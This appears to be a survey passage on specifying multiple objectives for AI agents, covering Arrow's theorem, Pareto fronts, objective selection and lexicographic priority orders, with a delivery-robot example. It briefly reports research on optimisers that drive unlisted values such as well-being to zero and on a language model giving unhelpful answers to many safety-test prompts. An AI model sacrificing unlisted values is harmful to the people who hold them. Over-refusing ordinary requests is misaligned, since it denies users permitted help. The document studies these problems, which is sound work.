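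Arrow allowed only rankings as inputs because he held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*). In 1970 Amartya Sen replaced the rankings with numerical utilities and asked which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them. He found that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless one can also compare those strengths between people. This is because, as the first step of the proof shows, changing each person's unit and zero point separately can turn any difference between two of that person's utilities into any other difference of the same sign.

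The table applies Sen's framework to objectives, using results that d'Aspremont and D'Ambrosio and Hedden present.

| What the designer treats as meaningful | Changes of scale that must not matter | Complete rankings available |
|---|---|---|
| Order within each objective | A separate increasing function for each | Priority orders only |
| Size of differences within each objective | A separate unit and zero point for each | Priority orders only |
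| Size of differences across objectives | A common change of unit, separate zero points | Also weighted sums |
| Levels across objectives | The same increasing function for all | Also ranking by the worst objective |
| Ratios within each objective | A separate unit for each, fixed zero points | Also weighted products, if no figure is negative |

Objectives often have different types of scale. The number of deliveries has a natural zero, for example, while customers' ratings may convey only an order. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about such mixtures. If the designer can't compare objectives across groups with different scales, any continuous ranking that meets the other conditions must rely on one group alone and can't use the remaining objectives even to break ties.

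*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies Arrow's theorem to an agent that is unsure which moral theory is correct. The paper argues that a theory should not gain influence merely because its numbers are larger. It therefore proposes a voting system in which each theory's influence is proportional to the probability the agent assigns to it. Designing such a system requires choosing which of Arrow's conditions to give up.

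### Whether objectives are like voters

Unlike a society, which owes each member a say, a company has no duty to give each of its objectives one. D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that some dimensions may matter more than others, so "dictatorship" is less objectionable here than in politics. But they doubt that one dimension usually has absolute priority. If avoiding collisions had absolute priority, the company would prefer a robot that never left the depot to policy A.

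The philosopher Susan Hurley raised a different objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Arrow's procedure must handle every combination of rankings because voters can hold any opinion, whereas a moral criterion ranks given options in only one way. Likewise, fewer collisions are always better, and a company with five known policies could write down a ranking of those five. This objection is weaker when the designer must specify the ranking before training, without knowing which value vectors the robot can reach. The proof also needs very few vectors. If A and B ranked equally, A and E would too, since both pairs have the same pattern. B and E would then have to rank equally, but B dominates E.

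A designer, unlike a society, may also know how the objectives compare. Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, conclude that the theorem applies only indirectly to engineering design. Hedden and Nebel think comparisons between dimensions are harder than comparisons between people, which at least concern the same thing, welfare. They still reject the invariance condition, which they think rests on too restrictive a conception of measurement. A less restrictive conception could allow the robot's company to judge that one collision outweighs 500 deliveries. This judgment is about collisions and deliveries, so it stays the same after a change of unit if the company converts the 500 too.

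### Ways out and the choices they require

A designer can give up completeness by leaving some pairs unranked, as Pareto dominance does. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) uses impossibility theorems from ethics to argue for giving AI systems partially ordered preferences or a probability distribution over complete rankings. But the robot still has to run some policy, and *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that choosing one from the Pareto front requires implicit weights, arbitrary tie-breaking or human judgment, and that human judgment on every decision does not scale. Scaling is less of a problem for a company that chooses a delivery policy once a year.

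A designer who accepts a priority order can keep all four conditions, but has to choose the order. Hausner's theorem, which starts from preferences over gambles, also leads to priority orders. The problem persists when several people judge the options on several dimensions. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* shows that conditions like Arrow's then make one dimension dominant, even if people's preferences within each dimension are similar enough to avoid the usual voting paradoxes.

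Majority voting among objectives ranks one policy above another if the first is better on more objectives than it is worse on. This rule doesn't depend on units, but it isn't always transitive. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models, with accuracy, response time and output length as the objectives. On a formal logic test, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two metrics to one. Using various triples of metrics, the paper finds such cycles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

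Gordienko and colleagues also identify cases in which cycles can't occur. One is single-peakedness, where the options can be arranged on a line so that each metric is best at one point and gets worse in both directions from there. The robot's front has this structure, since collisions and energy use are best at A and deliveries are best at D. Majority voting puts A first, by two objectives to one. If the company leaves out energy use, every pair on the front ties, so the result depends on which objectives it counts.

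Fixed reference levels let a ranking treat pairs with the same pattern differently. With a limit of 10 collisions per 1,000 shifts, the step from B to C stays within the limit and the step from C to D crosses it, so the company can rank C above both B and D, but it has to choose the limit. Grades such as "good", "acceptable" and "poor" work in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ranking options by their median grade satisfies Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. The designer still has to decide which collision rate and which number of deliveries get the same grade.

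A meaningful zero also serves as a reference level. D'Ambrosio and Hedden cite a theorem by Tsui and Weymark for figures that are never negative. If a complete, transitive and continuous ranking doesn't depend on the units and favours any policy that is better on every objective, it must order policies by a weighted product,

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} (V_i^{\pi})^{c_i}, \qquad c_i \ge 0,$$

with at least one positive exponent. A change of unit multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so the order stays the same.

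The company could raise the number of shifts per collision to the power c and multiply the result by deliveries per shift. D then comes first if c is below about 0.12, C if it is between 0.12 and 0.18, B if it is between 0.18 and 0.25, and A if it is higher. The exponent sets the exchange rate between percentage changes, so at c = 0.2, a 1% increase in shifts per collision counts as much as an increase of about 0.2% in deliveries per shift. As with a weighted sum, the winner also depends on which measure of safety the company uses. With equal exponents, A wins if the measure is shifts per collision, and D wins if it is the probability of a collision-free shift.

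Weighted products don't work for figures that can be positive or negative, such as profit. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel 2023) gives a simple proof that a continuous ranking must then depend on one objective alone. Nash's bargaining solution avoids negative figures by multiplying gains over a fallback outcome, which someone has to specify.

A ranking can also depend on which policies are available. If the company adds up each policy's ranks on the three objectives, A and B tie for first. Removing E puts A ahead, even though B dominates E. Gordienko and colleagues found that adding one language model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

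The designer can also state exchange rates. D'Aspremont shows that the ranking must be a weighted sum if the units have a fixed relation and the designer considers at least one trade between each pair of objectives to be even. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives weighted sums from an analogue of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning. If energy is left out, a company that considers 500 deliveries an even trade for one collision has ranked all five policies, with C first.

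## Choosing the objectives and how each is measured

Whether one policy dominates another depends on which objectives are listed, which direction counts as better for each, and how each is measured. The delivery company's front of A, B, C and D depends on its choices to count collisions, deliveries and energy use, to prefer more deliveries, fewer collisions and lower energy use, and to compare averages. Changing any of these choices may change the front.

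### Adding and dropping objectives

If the company drops deliveries from the list, A dominates every other policy because it has the fewest collisions and the lowest energy use. If the company keeps all three objectives and adds noise level as a fourth, E joins the front if it is the quietest of the five policies. B still beats E on the original three objectives, but no policy can dominate one that is better than all the others on some objective.

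Adding an objective removes a policy π from the Pareto front only if another policy ties with π on every original objective. Suppose π was on the original front and π′ dominates it on the longer list. Then π′ is at least as good as π on every original objective. If π′ were better on any of them, it would have dominated π originally, so the two must tie on all of them.

A company that is afraid of overlooking something might therefore make its list long, but the front would then exclude very little. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, study n random points whose coordinates are independent. If each point stands for a policy and each coordinate for one of k objectives, the expected size of the front for large n is roughly

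$$\frac{(\ln n)^{k-1}}{(k-1)!}.$$

The case of two objectives shows where the logarithm comes from. Line up the policies from best to worst on the first objective. The policy in position i is on the front exactly when it beats all i − 1 policies ahead of it on the second objective, which has probability 1/i. The expected size is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows like ln n. For any number of objectives, the exact expected size is

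$$n \int_{[0,1]^k} (1 - x_1 x_2 \cdots x_k)^{n-1} \, dx,$$

where $x_i$ is the probability that a random competitor beats the policy on objective i. For 1,000 policies, this gives the following sizes.

| Number of objectives | Expected policies on the front, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |

Ilienko and Jin show that almost no policies are dominated once the number of objectives exceeds about 2.9 ln n, where n is the number of policies. For 1,000 policies, that threshold is about 20 objectives, and a Pareto filter using that many would discard less than one policy on average.

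Real objectives are seldom independent. In the test problems of *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026), the number of Pareto-optimal solutions falls as the correlation between objectives rises. The robot's collisions and energy use tend to rise together, so counting both adds fewer solutions to the front than the table suggests, while counting objectives that conflict adds more.

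### Redundant, merged and split objectives

*Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction* (2022) calls an objective redundant if removing it leaves the set of Pareto-optimal solutions unchanged. An objective can be redundant because the designer calculates it from others. *Multiobjective Test Problems with Degenerate Pareto Fronts* (2018) states that adding a non-decreasing function of the existing objectives never changes the Pareto set. If one policy is at least as good as another on every existing objective, it is also at least as good on the new one, and if they tie on every existing objective, they also tie on the new one. For example, the Pareto set would stay the same if the company added profit as an objective, where profit rises with deliveries and falls with energy use.

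*Low-Rank Multi-Objective Linear Programming* (2025) points out that redundancy can also depend on which policies are available, and that several objectives may each be redundant on their own but not together. If the company drops either energy use or collisions from the robot's objectives, the front is still A, B, C and D. If it drops both, only D remains. Energy use would also stop being redundant if an engineer proposed a sixth policy with 6 collisions, 29 deliveries and 3 kWh. B beats this policy on collisions and deliveries, so the new policy would be on the front only because of its low energy use.

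For linear problems, *A Computational Approach to Essential and Nonessential Objective Functions* (2007) gives a test that works without knowing the available options. An objective is redundant if its coefficients are a weighted sum of the other objectives' coefficients, with no negative weights. An objective that fails this test may still be redundant.

An objective that is redundant for the front can still matter for the final choice. Energy use doesn't affect which policies are on the robot's front, but a company comparing B with C may care a great deal about the extra 2 kWh per shift.

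Merging objectives saves effort but, as with net deliveries, sets an exchange rate between them. Suppose the company replaces deliveries and energy use with profit, and a kilowatt-hour costs a tenth of what a delivery earns. The front on profit and collisions is still A, B, C and D. If a kilowatt-hour cost as much as three deliveries earn, B would dominate C and D, and the front would shrink to A and B. The front stays the same as long as a kilowatt-hour costs less than two deliveries earn, so the company doesn't need an accurate price for this merger. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) automates such mergers for correlated rewards. Its method is designed to preserve Pareto-optimality, and its tests include a task with sixteen objectives.

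Splitting has the opposite effect. The company could count collisions with people separately from collisions with objects. Suppose all of E's 15 collisions per 1,000 shifts are with kerbs and bins, while every other policy sometimes hits a person. E then joins the front. The total is an increasing function of the two counts, so keeping it on the list as well would not change the front. Splitting therefore works like adding an objective, and apart from ties it can only enlarge the front.

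Splitting an objective can leave the front unchanged but alter the results of other methods. If the company counted morning and afternoon deliveries as separate objectives, and both rose from A to D, the front would not change. But the majority vote among objectives, which put A first by two to one, would now be tied, because deliveries would have two votes.

### What decision analysts ask of a list

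*Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, sets out the standard criteria for a list of objectives. The list should be complete, covering everything important to the decision; operational, so that people can use it in an analysis; and decomposable, so that they can judge parts of it separately. It should also be as short as possible and avoid counting the same effect twice. Raiffa's earlier report, *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives* (1969), describes a hierarchical procedure for drawing up such a list, with examples from transport planning and medical treatment. The delivery company might start with "a good service", divide it into safety, output and cost, and keep dividing until it can measure each item.

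Completeness and brevity conflict, and the front sizes above show how adding objectives enlarges the Pareto front. The criteria don't determine how many objectives to include, so the company could defend three or six.

A long list may also include things that matter only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an agent whose reward function gives a small reward for an intermediate step. In its main example, reaching the final goal gives a large reward but commits the agent to a long unproductive period, so an agent that maximises its average reward stays at the intermediate step. The robot's battery charge is also only a means. If the company listed it as an objective, a policy of sitting on the charger all day would be on the Pareto front just because it keeps the battery fullest.

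### Objectives left off the list

The effect of leaving out an objective depends on how the agent finds its policy. If the company chooses among five fixed candidates, omitting noise means only that it may pick a noisy one. An agent that searches a large space of policies can do more damage, because it can sacrifice any unlisted objective for small gains on the listed ones.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The designer gives the agent a function of only J of these attributes to optimise, where J is less than L. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level there. If one were higher, the agent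 could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value of an outcome is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best outcome is 5 for each, a total of 20. A system that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement quality raises each to about 7.1 and reduces diversity and well-being to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

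Using a Pareto front instead of a single score doesn't help. In this model, every state on the front for the listed attributes has all omitted attributes at their lowest levels. If an omitted attribute were higher, the agent could again lower it to raise a listed one, and the new state would dominate the old one. The same is true under a strict priority order, because its outcome is always on the front.

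Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also state conditions under which omitting an attribute can do arbitrarily great harm. Feasible states above any given level of value must form a closed and bounded set, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that these conditions are too weak and too strong to explain when optimising an incomplete list does harm. They are too weak because the omitted attribute may not have far to fall. In Neth's example, value is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and $2^x + 2^y$ may be at most 20. Maximising x alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. For someone who starts with 3 of each, value falls from 6 to 4.25, but for someone who starts with 2 of each, it rises from 4 to 4.25. The conditions are too strong because they exclude every value function with a lower limit, even though harm is still possible under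 such functions.

Neth proposes a condition that is easier to check. It holds when some omitted feature is now above its lowest level and every feasible state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the present one. Optimising the incomplete list then eventually makes things worse than they are now. Suppose the company's present robot usually gives way to pedestrians, and the company would not trade it for one that never gives way, however many deliveries the new robot made. If giving way competes with deliveries for the robot's time, the company shouldn't leave giving way off the list. Neth's result does not include an estimate of how soon the harm begins.

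Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the agent keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, so any gain on a suitable function of the listed attributes is a real gain. But it is hard to make an agent preserve things that nobody has listed. In the second, people revise the list while the agent works, including at each stage the attributes that currently yield the most value for the resources they use. This guarantees improvement only if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the list.

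Even with a complete list of objectives, there is a risk that an agent will trade them off differently from people. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that for any point on the front, some continuous function that rises with every attribute has its maximum there. The worst outcome that a complete list allows is therefore the worst point on the front. Their example is a restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction but gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The theorem does not show that training is likely to produce such a function.

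For the robot, that point could be D. Adding objectives wouldn't remove D from the front, because no other policy achieves as many deliveries.

### Different measures of one goal

Two people who agree on an objective may still measure it differently. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) recommends measures that are unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. It distinguishes natural, proxy and constructed measures. For a robot's safety, the number of collisions would be a natural measure, the number of sudden stops a proxy, and a five-point rating by observers a constructed one.

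The designer must also decide how to summarise results that vary from run to run. One option is the expected discounted return. Another is the probability that a run satisfies a temporal logic formula, which is a formal statement about a sequence of events, such as "the robot never enters the road and eventually reaches the customer". This measure doesn't distinguish a run with one violation from a run with ten. A quantile, such as the delay that 95% of deliveries don't exceed, doesn't depend on how bad the worst 5% are.

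Comparing whole distributions of delays avoids choosing a single summary. One policy then counts as at least as punctual as another only if, for every length of delay, at least as large a share of its deliveries stays within that delay. But this makes many pairs of policies incomparable.

Suppose the company adds punctuality to its three objectives. Under B, 90% of deliveries arrive on time and 10% arrive 40 minutes late. Under E, every delivery is 5 minutes late. B beats E on the other objectives, so E is on the front only if the measure of punctuality ranks E above B.

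| Measure of punctuality | B | E | Is E on the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | No |
| Probability of arriving on time | 90% | 0% | No |
| Probability of arriving at most 10 minutes late | 90% | 100% | Yes |
| 95th percentile of delay | 40 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Whole distribution | Neither is better | Neither is better | Yes |

The second and third rows both use the probability of meeting a deadline and differ only in the deadline. None of these measures is an increasing function of another, so the front's invariance under such functions doesn't apply.

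The situations in which designers test a policy are also part of the measure. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, sampled answers from a language model and scored them for helpfulness and safety. On ordinary requests for help, the model scored well on helpfulness. On prompts designed to test safety, over 30% of its answers received the lowest helpfulness score, and increasing the number of samples per prompt from 16 to 64 didn't change the pattern. A developer who used only one set of prompts would misjudge how far the two goals conflict. The delivery company would make the same kind of mistake if it tested its robot only on empty streets.

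### Targets and opposing preferences

A Pareto filter also needs a direction of improvement for each objective. Wolfert (2026), in *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, objects that people often want a target value or an acceptable range instead of as much or as little as possible. The filter may then discard their favorite option, and is certain to keep it only if their overall preference always rises in the directions the filter assumes.

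Suppose the robot serves an office building whose staff can handle 28 parcels per shift, and any further parcels block the entrance. E delivers 28, but the company has already discarded it because B delivers 30. Hedden and Nebel advise measuring closeness to the ideal amount. The distances from 28 are 8 for A, 2 for B, 6 for C, 12 for D and 0 for E. With this measure, B now dominates C and D, and the front consists of A, B and E.

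Measuring the distance from a target solves the problem when everyone agrees on the target, though someone must also decide whether two parcels too many are as bad as two too few. In Wolfert's harder case, people want opposite things. In a construction project, for example, the operations team may want a longer schedule for some margin, while the commercial team may want a shorter one to earn revenue sooner. If a shop wants more robot deliveries and its neighbours want fewer, the company could list both wishes as separate objectives. But all five policies differ in their number of deliveries, so none would dominate another, and the Pareto filter would discard nothing.

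Wolfert would instead convert each result into a preference score for each person, put the scores on a common scale and add them with weights. This allows for targets and opposing wishes. It also brings back the weights that designers use a Pareto front to avoid, and applies them to people as well as objectives.

### Objectives learned from preferences

A designer who can't write down the objectives might try to learn them from human judgments. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* analyses a method that shows an expert two runs of a task. The expert can prefer either run or call them equally good or incomparable. The method then fits a statistical model with several reward functions to explain the answers. The designer must choose the number of reward functions in advance. According to the paper, finding the smallest number that reproduces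 a finite set of dominance judgments is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case.

In this model, the probability of each answer depends only on the sum of the differences between the two runs and on how much those differences vary across objectives. With two objectives, even unlimited data cannot determine which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well, including sets that mix the original ones.

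Suppose each of three objectives is replaced by twice the average of all three, minus the objective itself. If one run is better than another by 3 units on the first objective and ties on the others, its gains are (3, 0, 0) on the original objectives and (−1, 2, 2) on the new ones. Both lists add up to 3 and have the same standard deviation, so the model predicts the same answers. But the better run dominates the other only on the original objectives. The reverse can also happen, since gains of (−1, 2, 2) on the original objectives become (3, 0, 0) on the new ones. A learned front may therefore omit policies that belong on the true front.

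The paper proves that the policies that maximise the equally weighted sum of the learned objectives also maximise the equally weighted sum of the true ones. With two objectives, every policy that maximises a weighted sum of the learned objectives is also Pareto-optimal for the true ones, though the search may miss part of the Pareto front. With three, the paper guarantees this only for nearly equal weights, and bounds the error for other weights. An expert could remove the ambiguity by judging each objective separately, but someone would have to name the objectives first.

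## Choosing the priority order

Once the delivery company has its list of objectives, it can specify a strict priority order by ranking them, without setting exchange rates. It can rank k objectives in k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1 ways, which is 6 for the robot's three objectives and more than 3.6 million for ten.

The robot's six rankings lead to only two choices of policy.

| Top priority | Policies from best to worst | Choice |
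|---|---|---|
| Few collisions | A, B, C, E, D | A |
| Low energy use | A, B, E, C, D | A |
| Many deliveries | D, C, B, E, A | D |

Each row covers two rankings of the objectives. No two policies tie on any objective, so the top-ranked objective determines every comparison and the order of the other two never matters.

Exact ties are rare when results vary continuously. Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, plan paths for robots with physical limits on how they can move. Their software tries random control inputs, and two random paths almost never have exactly the same cost, so a strict priority order amounts to minimising the first cost alone. They therefore treat costs within a chosen tolerance as equal.

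Ties are more common in small discrete models. In an example from *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), leaving certain states carries a 10% risk of harm. From one starting state, the agent gives up a large reward because the route to it is riskier. From another, both directions are equally risky, so the agent goes for the reward.

A designer can also put several objectives on the same level, which raises the number of possible arrangements of three objectives from 6 to 13. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) favours ranking over weighting because weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret. But one method it reviews sorts rules into ranked classes and weights the rules within each class, so a designer must still set the trade-offs between rules of equal rank.

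### Hausner's theorem

D'Aspremont derived priority orders by requiring that units not matter. Hausner derived them in 1954 from preferences over gambles, which assign a probability to each outcome. For example, if no shift has more than one collision, a shift under policy B is a gamble with a 0.5% chance of a collision.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already shown that four conditions hold exactly when a person ranks gambles by the expected value of a single number, called utility. Two of them are completeness and transitivity. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, never changes their order. Continuity requires that if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q:

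$$\alpha p + (1 - \alpha) r \sim q \quad \text{for some } \alpha \in [0, 1].$$

Hausner dropped the continuity axiom. In Shakerinava and colleagues' restatement of his theorem, a person still ranks gambles by expected utility, but the utility of an outcome is a vector $u = (u_1, \dots, u_d)$, and the person compares expected vectors lexicographically.

These vectors are unique up to transformations of the form $u \mapsto Au + b$, where A is a lower-triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal. With two levels, this means

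$$u_1' = a_{11} u_1 + b_1, \qquad u_2' = a_{21} u_1 + a_{22} u_2 + b_2, \qquad a_{11}, a_{22} > 0.$$

The designer can change the unit and zero point of each level, and can also add any multiple of a higher level to a lower one. The addition doesn't change any comparison, because the lower level matters only when two gambles tie on the higher one, and then the addition shifts both lower-level scores by the same amount. If collisions come first, for example, the company can replace deliveries with "net deliveries", although the same replacement removed C and D from the Pareto front. It can't add deliveries to the collision count, because even a small multiple would let deliveries make up for collisions.

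The theorem describes preferences that a person already has, so it doesn't determine which objective the company should put first or how many levels there should be. *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* (Nakamura, 2000) notes that Hausner's method can produce infinitely many levels, and gives conditions under which n are enough. A company that is unsure of its order could try to learn it from choices people make. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar) proposes a method for this.

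### The Safety First axiom

Shakerinava and colleagues looked for a simple condition that leads to exactly two levels. They assume that one outcome, $o^{\dagger}$, is so bad that any chance of it is unacceptable when a safe alternative exists. Their Safety First axiom requires, for all gambles p and q over safe outcomes and every ε > 0,

$$\varepsilon\, o^{\dagger} + (1 - \varepsilon)\, p \prec q.$$

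This violates continuity. If p is better than q, adding any chance of $o^{\dagger}$ to p, however small, makes the result worse than q, so no mixture of p and $o^{\dagger}$ is exactly as good as q.

Together with independence, Safety First implies that the gamble with the higher probability of safety always ranks higher, and that expected utility among safe outcomes only breaks ties. Suppose the unsafe outcome is a shift with a collision, which has a 0.1% chance under policy A and a 0.5% chance under policy B. Independence allows the company to set aside the 0.1% that the two policies share. This leaves a comparison between a shift that is certain to be safe and one that has about a 0.4% chance of a collision. Safety First ranks the safe shift higher, so A ranks above B, although neither policy is completely safe.

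The designer still has to decide what counts as unsafe. In this model, a safe outcome has utility $(0, u'(o))$, where $u'$ is an ordinary utility function, and every unsafe outcome has utility $(-1, 0)$. If the company counts both a scratched bumper and a broken leg as unsafe, the two rank as equally bad. If it counts only the broken leg, extra deliveries can make up for any number of scratched bumpers.

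For tasks with many steps, Shakerinava and colleagues also assume that past events don't change preferences about the future, except that some events make everything after them irrelevant. An unsafe event is one of these, so its utility is (−1, 0) whatever happens next. A robot that had already hit someone would gain nothing from avoiding a second collision during the same shift. The company would have to stop the robot immediately or choose a different top objective, such as the expected number of collisions.

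Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that a lexicographic problem with finitely many states and actions has a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Such a policy always takes the same action in the same state. A constrained problem may require random actions, and its best stationary policy may depend on where the agent starts. The researchers attribute this difference to independence, which lexicographic problems satisfy but constrained problems violate.

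The proof assumes that the multiplier on future utility, which acts as a discount factor, is below 1 at every level. In the Safety First model the multiplier on safety is exactly 1, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. Discounting safety would meet the assumption, but a late collision would then count for less than an early one.

Shakerinava and colleagues caution that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only where objectives can't be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice. The delivery company's preferences probably don't satisfy Safety First, because it would rather run policy A than keep the robot in the depot.

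### A strict order compared with a large weight

A heavy penalty for collisions can have the same effect as putting them first in the priority order. Let p be the number of extra deliveries per shift needed to offset one extra collision per 1,000 shifts. With energy left out, A has the highest weighted sum whenever p is above 2.5, or 2,500 deliveries per collision. Any such p also reproduces the full ranking A, B, C, E, D.

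A company that puts collisions first doesn't have to choose among weights such as 3, 30 and 300 for a collision relative to a delivery, but it still commits to a weight above 2.5. Putting deliveries first has the same effect as a weight below 0.2. Only weights between 0.2 and 2.5 select B or C.

For a finite list of policies, there is always a weight on the higher-priority objective large enough to enforce the order. With two objectives, the designer can divide the largest difference on the lower-priority objective by the smallest nonzero difference on the higher-priority one and choose any weight above the result. For the robot this gives 20/4 = 5, twice the weight needed. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) uses this kind of weight to put completed work ahead of travel costs, and recommends the smallest weight that still enforces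 the order.

Razzaq and colleagues give a formula for any number of costs that are whole numbers no larger than some M. The cost with priority i out of k gets the weight $(M+1)^{k-i}$. If the company measures deliveries as the shortfall from 40, none of the robot's figures exceeds 40, and the weights are 1,681, 41 and 1. Preventing one collision per 1,000 shifts then improves the total by 1,681, while the other two objectives can worsen it by at most 41 × 40 + 40 = 1,680. With ten objectives on this scale, the top weight would be about 330 trillion, and the rounding errors of ordinary computer arithmetic could hide differences in the lowest-priority objective.

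A weight on collisions that makes a weighted sum agree with the strict order for one list of policies may not do so for another. Suppose an engineer proposes a policy with 1.1 collisions per 1,000 shifts and 30 deliveries per shift. The strict order still selects A, but the weighted sum selects the new policy unless the weight is above 100. For any weight, a policy with 10 more deliveries per shift than A and a small enough increase in collisions will have a better weighted sum than A.

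If the robot can be adjusted continuously, even a single problem may have no sufficient price. Suppose that x extra collisions per 1,000 shifts allow $10\sqrt{x}$ more deliveries than A makes. The weighted sum is then highest at

$$x = \frac{25}{p^2}.$$

A penalty of 5 leads to one extra collision per 1,000 shifts, and a penalty of 50 leads to 0.01. Any finite penalty still leads to some extra collisions.

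Other scalarizations can't solve the general problem either. Razzaq and colleagues prove that no function from vectors of real numbers to single numbers reproduces a strict order on all of them. A standard argument shows why. Suppose such a function u existed for collisions and deliveries. For each collision rate x, a policy with 21 deliveries ranks above one with 20, so there is a gap between u(x, 20) and u(x, 21). The gaps for different collision rates can't overlap, because a policy with a lower rate ranks higher regardless of deliveries. Each gap contains a fraction, so every real number x would have its own fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

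Scalarization with a weight of 3 works for a company with five known policies, so Razzaq and colleagues' conclusion that scalarization can't solve lexicographic planning problems is too strong for that case. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. A strict order is more useful to a designer who must write the specification before knowing which policies will be available, since it doesn't need a new weight each time the list of policies changes.

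### Orders that depend on the situation

One order may not suit every situation. Wray and colleagues let the designer divide the states into groups and give each group its own order. Their example is a car that can drive itself on main roads. When the driver is alert, travel time comes first, with a slack of 10 seconds. When the driver is tired, avoiding fatigue comes first. On a map of part of Boston, the resulting policy takes a direct route when the driver is alert and a longer route that the car can drive by itself when the driver is tired.

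Wray and colleagues also construct a problem in which no single set of weights reliably reproduces such a policy. It has four states and two objectives whose weights add up to 1. The agent can stay or leave in each state, and the conditional orders make it stay in all four. A weighted sum allows staying in both of the first two states only if the first objective's weight is exactly 1/3 and ties are broken the right way. In the other two states, that weight must be exactly 2/3. The example rules out weights that are the same in every state, but not weights that vary by state as the orders do.

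In tests on road maps from ten cities, planning with conditional orders took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as planning with a weighted sum on the same processor, so speed is not a strong reason to prefer weights in problems of this size.

A single strict order always selects a policy on the Pareto front, but a conditional order can select a combination of policies that is dominated. Suppose half of the robot's shifts are near schools, where the company puts collisions first, and half are on an industrial estate, where it puts deliveries first. The robot then uses policy A near schools and policy D on the estate. If each policy performs the same in both places, the overall averages are 20.5 collisions per 1,000 shifts, 30 deliveries and 6.5 kWh. Using policy B everywhere would give 5 collisions, 30 deliveries and 5 kWh, which is better on collisions and energy and equal on deliveries.

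The company could defend the combination by saying that collisions near schools are a separate objective, since A has fewer of them than B. It would then be splitting an objective as well as choosing an order, and would have to decide how far from a school the special order applies and whether it applies at night.

*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) makes these decisions explicit. The designer lists the possible contexts, assigns each state to one of them and gives each context an order. With three objectives and three contexts, there are 6³ = 216 ways to assign the orders. The designer must also rank the contexts, because a state can fit several. In one example, a car puts travel time first on highways and pedestrian safety first in cities. In construction zones it puts avoiding uneven surfaces first, ahead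 of pedestrian safety, an order many people would dispute.

The ranking of contexts also settles conflicts between their policies. The policy for one context may send a robot into an area where another context's policy sends it back, so it never reaches its goal. The method of Rustagi and colleagues detects such loops and recalculates the policies for lower-ranked contexts while keeping those for higher-ranked ones fixed. In a simulated warehouse, the robot reached its goal in 83% of trials without this step and in all trials with it. The ranking in that test put slippery areas first, normal operation second and corridors with human workers last, so the first policy to change was the one that avoids inconveniencing workers.

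Rustagi and colleagues also tried to learn which context each state belongs to from ten expert demonstrations per problem. The robot then reached its goal in over 96% of trials in two simulated settings but in only 62.8% in a third, a taxi service. They attribute the lower rate to wrongly assigned contexts. A designer must still supply the contexts, their orders and their ranking. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that such priorities often rest on experts' subjective judgment and have serious ethical implications.

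### Harmlessness before helpfulness in a language model

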